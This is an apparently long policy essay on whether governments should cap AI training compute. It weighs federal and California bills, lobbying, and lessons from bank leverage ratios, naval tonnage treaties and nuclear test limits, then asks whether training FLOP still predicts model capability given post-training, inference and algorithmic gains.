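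The argument turned to a specific federal bill in October 2026, when Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Sacks wrote in a post on 17 October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written, "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post.

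Sacks returned to the point on 30 November, after Dario Amodei again called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. The costs would therefore reach smaller firms and independent developers, who could absorb them less easily than richer companies. This fixed-cost argument does not depend on what Anthropic intended.

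Rental prices give a rough idea of who would be affected. At the rate used earlier for Nvidia's H100, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours, which would cost about $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion. A startup with good investors could afford the smaller run, so Sacks is right that the threshold reaches far below the frontier. If the price of computation halved every two years, the smaller run would cost about $3.5 million after four years, which supports his word "eventually."

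How much this matters depends on what the bill would require above the threshold, and safety advocates criticized the draft for requiring too little. The draft would have outside evaluators assess developers but let the evaluators certify themselves, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If he is right, the audits would do little for safety, but they also wouldn't cost a startup much, so the bill could hardly be a serious barrier to small companies.

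The draft would also make it hard for the government to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block it, and the court would consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the model would have to threaten harm on the scale SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and would not let the department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model.

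Hashim thinks Anthropic is protecting its business after the executive branch targeted it. He quotes Mowshowitz, who thinks the company fears enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. If so, Anthropic would be acting out of the same kind of self-interest as the opponents of SB 53. A company worried about what officials might do to it wants weak enforcement, which helps its rivals too.

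*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said policymakers had wanted to know what the company's proposals would look like as a bill. He said Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices and had left out some of what it would like to see in law. He later conceded that the language on state laws was "not precise enough." His account shows how lawmakers can come to depend on industry without any pressure. They ask a company for help, the company drafts the first version, and everyone else has to argue for changes to it. Publishing such drafts when companies submit them would let smaller firms and safety groups object sooner.

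Sacks argued in September 2026 that product liability, enforced by the courts, should discipline AI companies instead of a system of government approval, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability would spare a startup the yearly cost of compliance as long as its product did no harm, and it would leave companies fewer rules to lobby over. But liability works mainly after the damage has happened, which is too late for the disasters that advocates of a cap want to prevent.

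In August, Sacks warned that government approval would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage to China. A columnist at Fortune (2026) replied that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. Safety rules and competition can coexist, but restaurants are an unusually favorable example. Opening one costs far less than a billion-dollar training run, so regulation can deter many would-be owners and still leave a city with thousands of restaurants. If rules deterred two potential competitors to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the AI market might look very different.

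One practical answer to Sacks's objection is to add a second threshold based on money, as SB 53 and AB 1 do. Mowshowitz also defends AB 1 and SB 27 against the charge of regulatory capture, arguing that their meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier companies and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. That seems right for SB 27, which may have other faults but would limit how the largest developers use their computing power without restricting their smaller competitors.

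### How a cap would affect competition

A cap on training runs would take away one of the incumbents' main advantages, their ability to pay for much larger runs than anyone else. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a startup with about $14 million for computing could do a training run as large as Google could. Incumbents would probably still get more out of the same compute, because they would have better data, more experienced researchers and enough chips to run many experiments. But the gap would be smaller than it is now, when a leading run can cost a hundred times as much.

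Anyone well below the cap could also follow it cheaply, but the enforcement process might be expensive for them. At the rental price assumed above, the runs that would need approval under MIRI's draft treaty cost from about $14,000 to $1.4 million. A university group that planned to spend $20,000 on a run would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. A large company could hire staff to deal with the inspectors, but the university group might decide not to do the run. The approval requirement could burden small developers more than SB 53, which does not apply to them.

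Companies would also lobby over the number in a cap. They already tried to raise the threshold in the EU AI Act, although crossing it brings only extra duties. Under a cap, the difference between 10^26 and 10^27 could decide whether a company may build its next model, so companies would have reason to spend far more on influencing the choice. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, a cap increases R, the amount a company stands to gain if officials hear only its side.

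Companies would disagree about where to set the cap. One with a very large stock of chips would prefer a high cap, or none. One with unusually efficient training methods might prefer a low cap, because it could get more from each FLOP than its competitors. Lobbying over a single number is at least easy to notice, because journalists and voters can see that a limit has risen tenfold. Few people would spot a change to how detailed rules define a reportable incident.

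Exceptions to a cap are harder to monitor. MIRI's proposed treaty would allow some, for uses such as medical technology. The first company to get permission for a large medical model would have something its competitors could not legally build. Officials would need technical advice to judge whether the model could also do general-purpose work, and much of that advice would probably come from companies like the applicant. Yudkowsky's refusal to allow exceptions would leave companies with much less to lobby for, though it looks extreme.

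The largest benefit to incumbents would come from grandfathering, which means exempting what already existed when a rule took effect. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 imposed stricter standards on new power plants than on old ones, which gave owners a reason to keep the old plants running. Similarly, if governments capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP today but let companies keep their existing models, the owners of models trained with 10^27 could go on selling them, while a new competitor could use only a tenth of the compute.

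Better training methods would narrow this gap. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, competitors could match a 10^27 model within a 10^26 cap after about two years. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24, they would need a little over six years. But MIRI would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, so competitors might never catch up. The treaty's limit on post-training would keep the owners from improving their old models much, but they could still charge for access to models that nobody else was allowed to build.

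Open models released before the cap would reduce the incumbents' advantage, because competitors could use them. The incumbents' lead would then depend on how much better their closed models were than the best open ones. Governments could remove the lead completely by banning existing models above the limit, as Miotti and Wasil proposed, but people would lose tools they already rely on. They could instead make the owners license these models to competitors on equal terms, or set a date for retiring them. Officials would then need the companies' help to decide on fair prices, security requirements and exceptions.

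People who support a cap because they fear extinction may find a protected market for old models an acceptable tradeoff. It is a more serious problem for those who support a cap because they distrust the leading AI companies. It could also undermine the cap before it takes effect, because a company that expects a limit next year, and expects to keep whatever it has trained by then, has a strong reason to start its largest possible run now.

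## Simple limits and complex rules in banking, naval treaties and nuclear testing

Bank regulators have used a crude limit and a detailed one at the same time, so researchers can compare how well each worked. The 1922 naval treaty and the 1974 nuclear test treaty had no detailed alternative alongside them, but they show how governments behave under a simple limit that some of them would rather exceed.

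### Why a crude limit can be easier to enforce

In 2001 the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argued that governments often forbid or restrict an activity that economists would prefer to tax because such limits are easier to enforce. One of their examples is the sale of alcohol on Sundays. If the law bans it, an inspector only has to drive past the shop, and any neighbor can report that it is open. If the law puts an extra tax on Sunday sales, someone has to check the accounts, and the owner may have recorded Sunday's sales as Saturday's.

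In their model, an enforcer gains A from proving a violation in court, which costs c. Anyone can notice a breach of the ban for free, but discovering an unpaid tax costs a further K. The enforcer will therefore act on the ban if A is greater than c, and on the tax only if A is greater than K + c. If A is $50,000, c is $20,000 and K is $100,000, the enforcer will enforce the ban but not the tax, which would cost $120,000 to enforce.

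A ban also stops firms whose gains from the activity exceed the harm to society, whereas a tax would let them pay and carry on. In this model, a tax that works is therefore better than a ban. A ban is better than a tax that nobody enforces, but only because Glaeser and Shleifer assume that the activity does more harm than good when everyone is free to do it.

For AI, K would be the cost of discovering that a company had broken a detailed safety rule, for example by leaving a bad test result out of its safety case. That could take experts months, and regulators such as Europe's AI Office have few of them. With a cap on training runs, regulators would only have to check a number. An employee could also report an oversized run more easily than an inadequate safety test. But outsiders can't see a run's FLOP count, so a cap has this advantage only if someone can find a cheap way to measure it.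 Most opponents of a cap would also reject the assumption about harm, because they think the larger training runs it would forbid are mostly beneficial.

### Two ways to limit a bank's risk

Banks fund themselves mostly with borrowed money, including deposits. The rest is capital, which comes mainly from shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A leverage ratio is a bank's capital divided by its total assets, regardless of their risk. A risk-weighted ratio uses the same capital, but each asset is first multiplied by a weight that regulators set according to its risk. The first international standard, the Basel Accord of 1988, had just five weights, including 0% for the safest government bonds, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for business loans.

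Suppose two banks each have $100 billion in assets. One rule requires capital equal to 8% of risk-weighted assets, and the other requires 3% of all assets.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $60 billion in government bonds, $40 billion in mortgages | $100 billion in business loans |
| Risk-weighted assets | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| Capital needed under the risk-weighted rule | $1.6 billion | $8 billion |
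| Capital needed under the leverage ratio | $3 billion | $3 billion |

The risk-weighted rule makes Bank B hold five times as much capital as Bank A, which is reasonable if the weights are right. If they are wrong, and Bank A loses 4% on its mortgages, the loss uses up its entire $1.6 billion of capital. The leverage ratio would have left it with $1.4 billion, but it treats Bank B as if it were no riskier than Bank A.

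In 2004 regulators agreed on a revised accord, introduced from 2007, that let banks use internal models to calculate their own weights for loans, subject to a supervisor's approval. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a paper by two Bank of England officials, estimated that a large bank's models could easily have several million parameters, often based on only a few years or decades of data. Successive versions of the accord grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010.

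### Which ratio predicted failure

Haldane and Madouros tested both ratios on about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help during the financial crisis. The leverage ratio, though cruder, was the better predictor of which banks got into trouble. Those 37 banks had entered the crisis with leverage ratios on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the others', a statistically significant difference. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly.

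Haldane and Madouros found the reverse among about 8,500 American banks, most of them small. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. They suggest that risk weights may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to estimate. Another possibility is that American banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, which may have led them to seek riskier assets that required no extra capital under that ratio.

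Later studies also had mixed results. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang examined 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio did better for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. In *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012) found that the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor in some circumstances.

The possible effect of the American leverage rule is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people have a reason to target it. A cap on training runs could have the same effect. Researchers learned how training compute relates to ability when no developer had to keep its runs under a legal limit. Under a cap, companies would work much harder on whatever the FLOP count leaves out, and training compute could become a less reliable guide to ability.

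Simple measures also sometimes predict better because a model with many parameters can fit chance patterns in a small sample. Haldane and Madouros fitted a model with several indicators of a bank's health to random groups of 100 American banks, then used it to predict failures among other banks. It did worse than assuming that every bank had the same average chance of failing. With groups of 1,000 banks, it beat that assumption but still did worse than a single measure of how much cash and government debt a bank held.

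Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014) similarly found in *Taking uncertainty seriously* that simple methods can beat complex ones for setting capital requirements, especially when data are scarce or extreme losses are fairly common. Short decision trees, which classify banks using a few yes-or-no questions in turn, could predict bank failures about as well as standard statistical models that needed more information.

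Data on AI catastrophes are even scarcer, which is a reason to distrust detailed estimates of a model's risk but also makes any particular cap hard to justify. Haldane and Madouros used the crisis to calculate that the largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7% to guard against failure, more than twice the new international minimum of 3%. There are no past AI disasters that could be used to calculate whether 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP is the right limit. Haldane and Madouros also warn that choosing a good simple rule takes experience, and nobody has much experience with highly capable AI.

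### What banks did with their own models

Germany introduced the model-based rules in 2007, one group of loans at a time. For several years, a large bank's own estimates of default risk determined how much capital it needed for some of its loans but not for others. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses this gradual introduction to test whether banks changed their estimates when capital depended on them. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined the capital requirement, although a company that borrowed from two banks should have had about the same chance of default at both.

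The banks understated risk most where doing so saved them the most capital. Companies whose loans the banks rated safest defaulted almost ten times as often as the banks had estimated. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital, an increase of 76%. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests they knew about the risk.

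Behn and colleagues also consider explanations in which nobody is trying to mislead the regulator. For instance, the bank most optimistic about a borrower may offer the best terms and win the loan, so it would end up holding loans whose risk its model had underestimated. Banks would still have too little capital as a result.

Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study used their own models, because the systems were expensive to set up. Those banks then increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. The simpler rule would have given them less of an advantage over small banks, whether or not they influenced how regulators designed the complex one.

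This is probably the most useful banking evidence for AI policy, because German supervisors approved the banks' models and the estimates still came out too low. The supervisors reviewed hundreds of models one at a time, which made it hard to see a pattern across them. Behn and colleagues doubt that having supervisors write the models would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted to those as well. Under SB 53, no supervisor has to approve large developers' assessments of their own models. An AI rule that lets a company do more when its estimated risk is lower would also tempt it to underestimate risk. That would be harder to police than in banking, because regulators can check a bank's estimates against later defaults but can't check an estimate of the chance of human extinction that way.

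### Why regulators kept both rules

A leverage ratio on its own rewards banks for taking more risk. Bank A could sell all its government bonds and buy business loans, which pay more interest, and it would still need only $3 billion in capital. The Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025) gives this reason for loosening the leverage standard for the largest American banks. Regulators wanted the standard to be a backstop to the risk-weighted rules, because a leverage ratio that is usually stricter than those rules discourages banks from safe, low-profit business such as trading government debt. The change took effect in April 2026 and lowers the affected parent companies' capital requirements by less than 2% in total, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025).

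With both rules in force, Bank A could swap far fewer of its bonds for business loans. After it had swapped $17.5 billion, its risk-weighted assets would reach $37.5 billion, and 8% of that is $3 billion. Any further swap would require more capital. *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) studied European banks between 2005 and 2014 and found that the effect was small. Banks with leverage ratios below the planned minimum increased their risk-weighted assets by an extra 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points of total assets. The additional capital more than made up for this, so the banks were less likely to get into trouble, even when the researchers assumed that the increase in risk was three times as large.

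Regulators have also let more small American banks choose to meet only a leverage ratio. By September 2026, only 60 community banks were still ineligible (Walker, 2026, *CBLR overhaul opens door to 348 more banks*). The option spares small banks the cost of calculating risk weights, but Haldane and Madouros found the leverage ratio most informative for the largest banks.

Experience with banks favors using a cap together with detailed rules. A high cap could protect against risk assessments that turn out to be wrong, and detailed rules could deal with the differences between models below it. But a leverage ratio doesn't limit a bank's size, because the bank can grow by raising more capital. A developer that reached a training-run cap could not do larger runs, however much it spent on safety. The bank rule is therefore good evidence that a crude measure can be useful, but weaker evidence for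 a fixed maximum.

### Battleships and the 35,000-ton limit

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could barely afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty limited the total tonnage of each country's battleships and battlecruisers, and banned new ones above 35,000 tons or with guns larger than 16 inches. The signatories also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years.

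Even a limit set in tons needed a definition of a ship's weight. A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship, so it changes with the ship's load. The treaty used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Leaving out fuel suited Britain and the United States, whose fleets had to cross oceans. A battleship of 35,000 tons by this measure could weigh well over 40,000 when it went to sea. A law capping training runs would similarly have to define which calculations count, and each company would prefer to leave out the kind it uses most.

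Negotiators also argued over ships that already existed. The original American plan would have scrapped Japan's *Mutsu*, which the Americans considered unfinished. Japan insisted on keeping it. In return, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain could build two new ones. Britain also kept the 41,200-ton battlecruiser *Hood*. If governments announced a training-run cap in advance, companies would probably have similar disputes over runs under way when it took effect.

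The treaty ended the battleship race. The three largest navies scrapped or canceled dozens of ships, and apart from the two American and two British ships in that bargain, no signatory completed a new battleship until the late 1930s. But some of the competition moved to other types of ship. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies built many at that limit. It also did not count aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less, and Japan designed a small carrier, the *Ryujo*, to take advantage of this. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty counted small carriers too and limited the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

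A training-run cap would probably also push developers toward whatever it left out, such as inference or many smaller runs. Naval negotiators took eight years to extend their limits to the ships that countries had built instead. AI companies could change their methods within months, so a cap would need much faster amendments or a broader definition from the start.

Some countries also broke the limits. The treaty required each government to report the displacement and dimensions of new battleships, but it gave nobody a right to inspect them. In 1934 Italy began building two battleships that it declared at 35,000 tons but that displaced more than 40,000. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers were well over 10,000 tons. British dockyard workers got a close look at one of them, the *Gorizia*, only because it came to Gibraltar for repairs in 1936 after an explosion on board.

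Some cases were arguable. The treaty let the United States convert two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, but the finished ships were about 36,000 tons each. The navy relied on a clause that let countries add 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to their existing large warships, though it was disputable whether that clause covered conversions.

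The naval limits held fairly well for more than a decade without inspections, partly because battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign diplomats could watch. A training run can finish in a few months, and a data center looks the same from outside whether it is training one enormous model or answering customers' questions. A battleship 15% over the limit was somewhat better protected or faster, but it would not have decided a war. Advocates of a cap fear that a single oversized training run could kill everyone, so they would need much better compliance than the naval powers achieved.

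Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which then expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

### Nuclear tests and the 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. From March 1976, it banned underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The two countries had already agreed in 1963 not to test in the atmosphere, in space or under water. A companion treaty applied the same limit to nuclear explosions for purposes such as digging canals, because otherwise either country could have called a large weapons test a construction project.

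The number prevented arguments over what words mean, as Scher and colleagues point out, but the two countries spent more than a decade arguing about measurement instead. Each estimated the other's explosions from seismic waves. The magnitude of the waves, m, rises with the yield in kilotons, Y, roughly according to

m = a + 0.8 × log₁₀ Y,

where a depends on the rock around the explosion and deep below it.

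American scientists knew the yields of tests in Nevada, so they could calibrate the formula relating seismic magnitude to yield for that site. But the rock deep beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, where an explosion of the same size produced a magnitude roughly 0.35 higher. In the formula, magnitude rises by 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield, so anyone who applied the Nevada version to Kazakhstan without a correction would have overestimated the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have looked like one of about 410.

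American analysts made a correction, but they disagreed about how large it should be. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the tests were consistent with the limit. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment agreed with the seismologists. The treaty provided for an exchange of geological data and the yields of some past tests, which would have helped settle the matter. But the exchange would take place only after both countries had ratified the treaty, and the United States was reluctant to ratify a limit that it did not think it could verify.

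The two governments broke the deadlock with a joint experiment in 1988, when each measured an explosion at the other's test site. The Americans favored lowering a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and technicians calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. In June 1990 the two countries signed a new verification protocol, far longer than the treaty's five articles. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could take measurements at the site and use seismic stations in the testing country. For any test planned above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to examine the rock.

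The treaty came into force in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last test, and the United States carried out its last in 1992, so the new procedures got little use. But both countries had said they would respect the limit from 1976, and they seem to have done so. Rivals can therefore follow a simple limit before they agree on how to verify it, at least when it leaves them room to continue. At 150 kilotons, both countries could keep developing most of the weapons they wanted, and they could test parts of a larger design at reduced yield. Under a high cap, AI developers might similarly test a new method in small runs and predict how it would work in a large one.

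A cap on training runs would also need a stated margin of error. In 1974 the two governments agreed not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations. An AI treaty could similarly allow for small errors in the FLOP count, and the parties could practice measuring each other's runs before the limit took effect.

But seismometers can detect a large underground nuclear explosion from thousands of miles away, whether or not the government reports it, while a training run produces no comparable signal. Outsiders may be able to observe a data center's electricity use and cooling, but these don't reveal how many of its calculations went into one model. To find that out, inspectors would need the developer's records or some way of monitoring the chips.

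## Does training compute still track what a model can do?

Even if inspectors could measure every training run exactly, a cap would work only if a run's size were a good guide to what the resulting model can do. It was a fairly good guide until about 2023, but since then developers have got much of their improvement from better training methods, post-training and inference. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less compute than the threshold in California's SB 53.

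### What scaling laws predict

Researchers find a scaling law by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022. If a developer divides its compute sensibly between parameters and tokens, the law has roughly the form

loss = E + k × C^(−0.15),

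where C is the training compute in FLOP, loss is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, and E and k are constants. E is a floor, about 1.69 in DeepMind's data, that no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the error above that floor, since 10^(−0.15) is about 0.7. With DeepMind's constants, the predicted loss is about 1.91 at 10^24 FLOP, 1.85 at 10^25 and 1.80 at 10^26.

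A developer that multiplies its training compute by the same factor every year should see its models' loss fall by less each year. A better model design or cleaner data lets it reach the same loss with less compute.

Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, as Yudkowsky remarked in a comment on OpenAI's chart, quoted by Mowshowitz. But models with lower loss were generally better at most tasks, and for some years nearly all training compute went into pretraining, which lowers loss. Pretraining took 90% to 99% of the total when European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. A compute threshold was therefore a reasonable way to find the most capable models at the time.

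### Newer models that beat larger ones

Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, made an early case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that the thresholds governments had chosen would probably fail to reduce risk. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion. By the rule of thumb for estimating training compute, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of Falcon's roughly 3.8 × 10^24.

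MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would have forbidden Falcon and allowed the better model. However, Hooker's examples mostly compare an older model with a newer one. They are good evidence that a given number of FLOP produces more ability as time passes, but weaker evidence against using compute to compare models of the same age. Hooker was also criticizing trigger thresholds, and she suggested ones that would change as the field advances and include other measures of risk.

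### What post-training adds

In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers make them with reinforcement learning, which at first took little compute. In a 2025 analysis written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of graduate-level science questions and 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

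Some of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better evidence because its developers tested it throughout its reinforcement learning. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps, which took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek-R1, built on the same pretrained model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, so R1-Zero's reinforcement learning probably took around 7 × 10^23. That stage alone would have violated MIRI's treaty, which limits post-training to 10^23 FLOP. A cap with a single limit for the whole run would have counted those FLOP the same as pretraining FLOP.

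Post-training can also make a model more capable without lowering its pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3, a later reasoning model, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that from April 2024 the best score on its index of ability rose almost twice as fast as before. This speedup coincided with the shift to reasoning models, which suggests that they were responsible, although companies changed other things in those years too.

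In 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. Growth that fast can't last long, because post-training soon takes up most of a company's chips. Post-training will then be a noticeable part of the total compute under a law that counts all training. The large gains from very little compute may therefore have been partly specific to the first reasoning models.

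Developers can also get more from a small run through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the detailed output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the larger model. Under a cap, only a company that already owned a very large model could distill it into new ones that stayed within the limit, which would add to the advantage that grandfathering gives incumbents.

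What a model can do also depends on the software around it. Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's model access to programming tools and files, can do far more than the same model in a chat window, and connecting the tools takes no training compute.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that nearly every major AI regulation then in force or in draft assumed larger pretraining runs were the main source of progress, and that recent events had undermined this assumption. SB 53, which California enacted later that year, partly addresses the problem by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Epoch AI was less pessimistic. It expected the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute, so a threshold could still pick out models for closer scrutiny even if it predicted their abilities badly. A cap would need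 to predict abilities better than that, because it forbids a training run before anyone can examine the model.

### Buying ability with inference

A developer can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute each time it runs the model. The model might write out a longer chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. One rough estimate from 2025 is that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. A model trained at a cap of 10^24 FLOP might then match one trained with 10^26, if its owner paid for the extra inference compute.

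If an answer normally costs one cent, it costs $1 to $10 with 100 to 1,000 times more inference. Few people would pay that for help with an email, but a company would pay it for a step in designing a new drug or a better training method, and someone planning a cyberattack might too. A cap would therefore hold back cheap, everyday uses more than a small number of valuable or dangerous ones.

Using more compute to run a model can replace only some of the compute used to train it. This works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where someone can check the answers and pick the right one from a thousand attempts. It also adds to the owner's costs with every use, while a large training run costs the same however many people use the model. A country that wanted to run millions of AI researchers at once would still need a great many chips, and those chips would be a better target for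 a government than the training run.

### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret from competitors. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier, and some had used considerably less compute than that. He said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute.

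McCandlish explained that many recent gains had come from better algorithms, not just more compute. He expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. He still considers compute essential to AI development, but he thinks regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

McCandlish confirmed that the low totals include post-training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. But he was speaking only of most models. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of training runs, replied in the thread that the company's largest models had probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. He used 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a working figure for Claude Fable 5.0 and guessed that the next big run would take about 1.5 × 10^27. If he is right, Anthropic still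 expects more compute to provide something that better methods alone do not.

Four days before McCandlish's statement, David Sacks had argued that leading models took about 10^27 FLOP. Both men may be right about different companies. If so, models of the same age and similar ability can differ tenfold or more in training compute, and a cap would constrain one developer much more than another. McCandlish thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he concedes that the company can't see their figures.

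The consequences for a cap depend on where governments set it. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP would have allowed most, and possibly all, of the Claude models of 2026. MIRI's limit of 10^24 is a hundred times lower than 10^26, so McCandlish's figures do not show that anyone can build such a model within it. But the gap is smaller than the thousandfold one that someone would have expected if they believed a frontier model needed 10^27 FLOP.

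The figures matter more immediately for SB 53, which covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish said this threshold had kept the Hugging Face attack out of the law's scope. The law's narrow definition of a reportable incident may be another obstacle, since even with a lower threshold, a company would not have to report an attack that injured nobody. Broadening the definition alone would still leave out models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

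Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, the figure that AB 1 would adopt. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because more of its models fall between the two figures.

California's administration has proposed relying less on what companies decide for themselves. In November its Government Operations Agency recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also wants the state to be able to shut down a model in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Standards that really applied to every company would not miss a dangerous model because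 it was too small, but they would also burden harmless developers, which thresholds are meant to avoid.

### How fast the compute needed is falling

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as MIRI assumed, then after five years 10^24 FLOP could train a model as capable as one that takes 243 times as much compute now (3^5 = 243). To stay equally strict, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall below 10^22 by then, which would forbid runs that ten H100 chips can finish in a month.

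The threefold figure comes from research on language models released between 2012 and 2023, which estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The plausible range was wide, from five to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly falls of about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The table adds a tenfold yearly fall to illustrate much faster progress.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What a run of 10^24 FLOP is worth after five years, in today's FLOP | When an equally strict cap passes below 10^22 |
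|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.9 × 10^25 | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.2 years |
| 5.3-fold | 4.2 × 10^27 | 2.8 years |
| 10-fold | 10^29 | 2 years |

More recent work does not agree on a replacement. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guessed that progress in pretraining loss alone had been somewhat slower than threefold a year, partly because companies had shifted attention to reinforcement learning and better data. These can improve what a model does much more than its loss, so total progress was probably faster. For 2026, Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods made each FLOP about three times as valuable in less than a year, before any gains from post-training.

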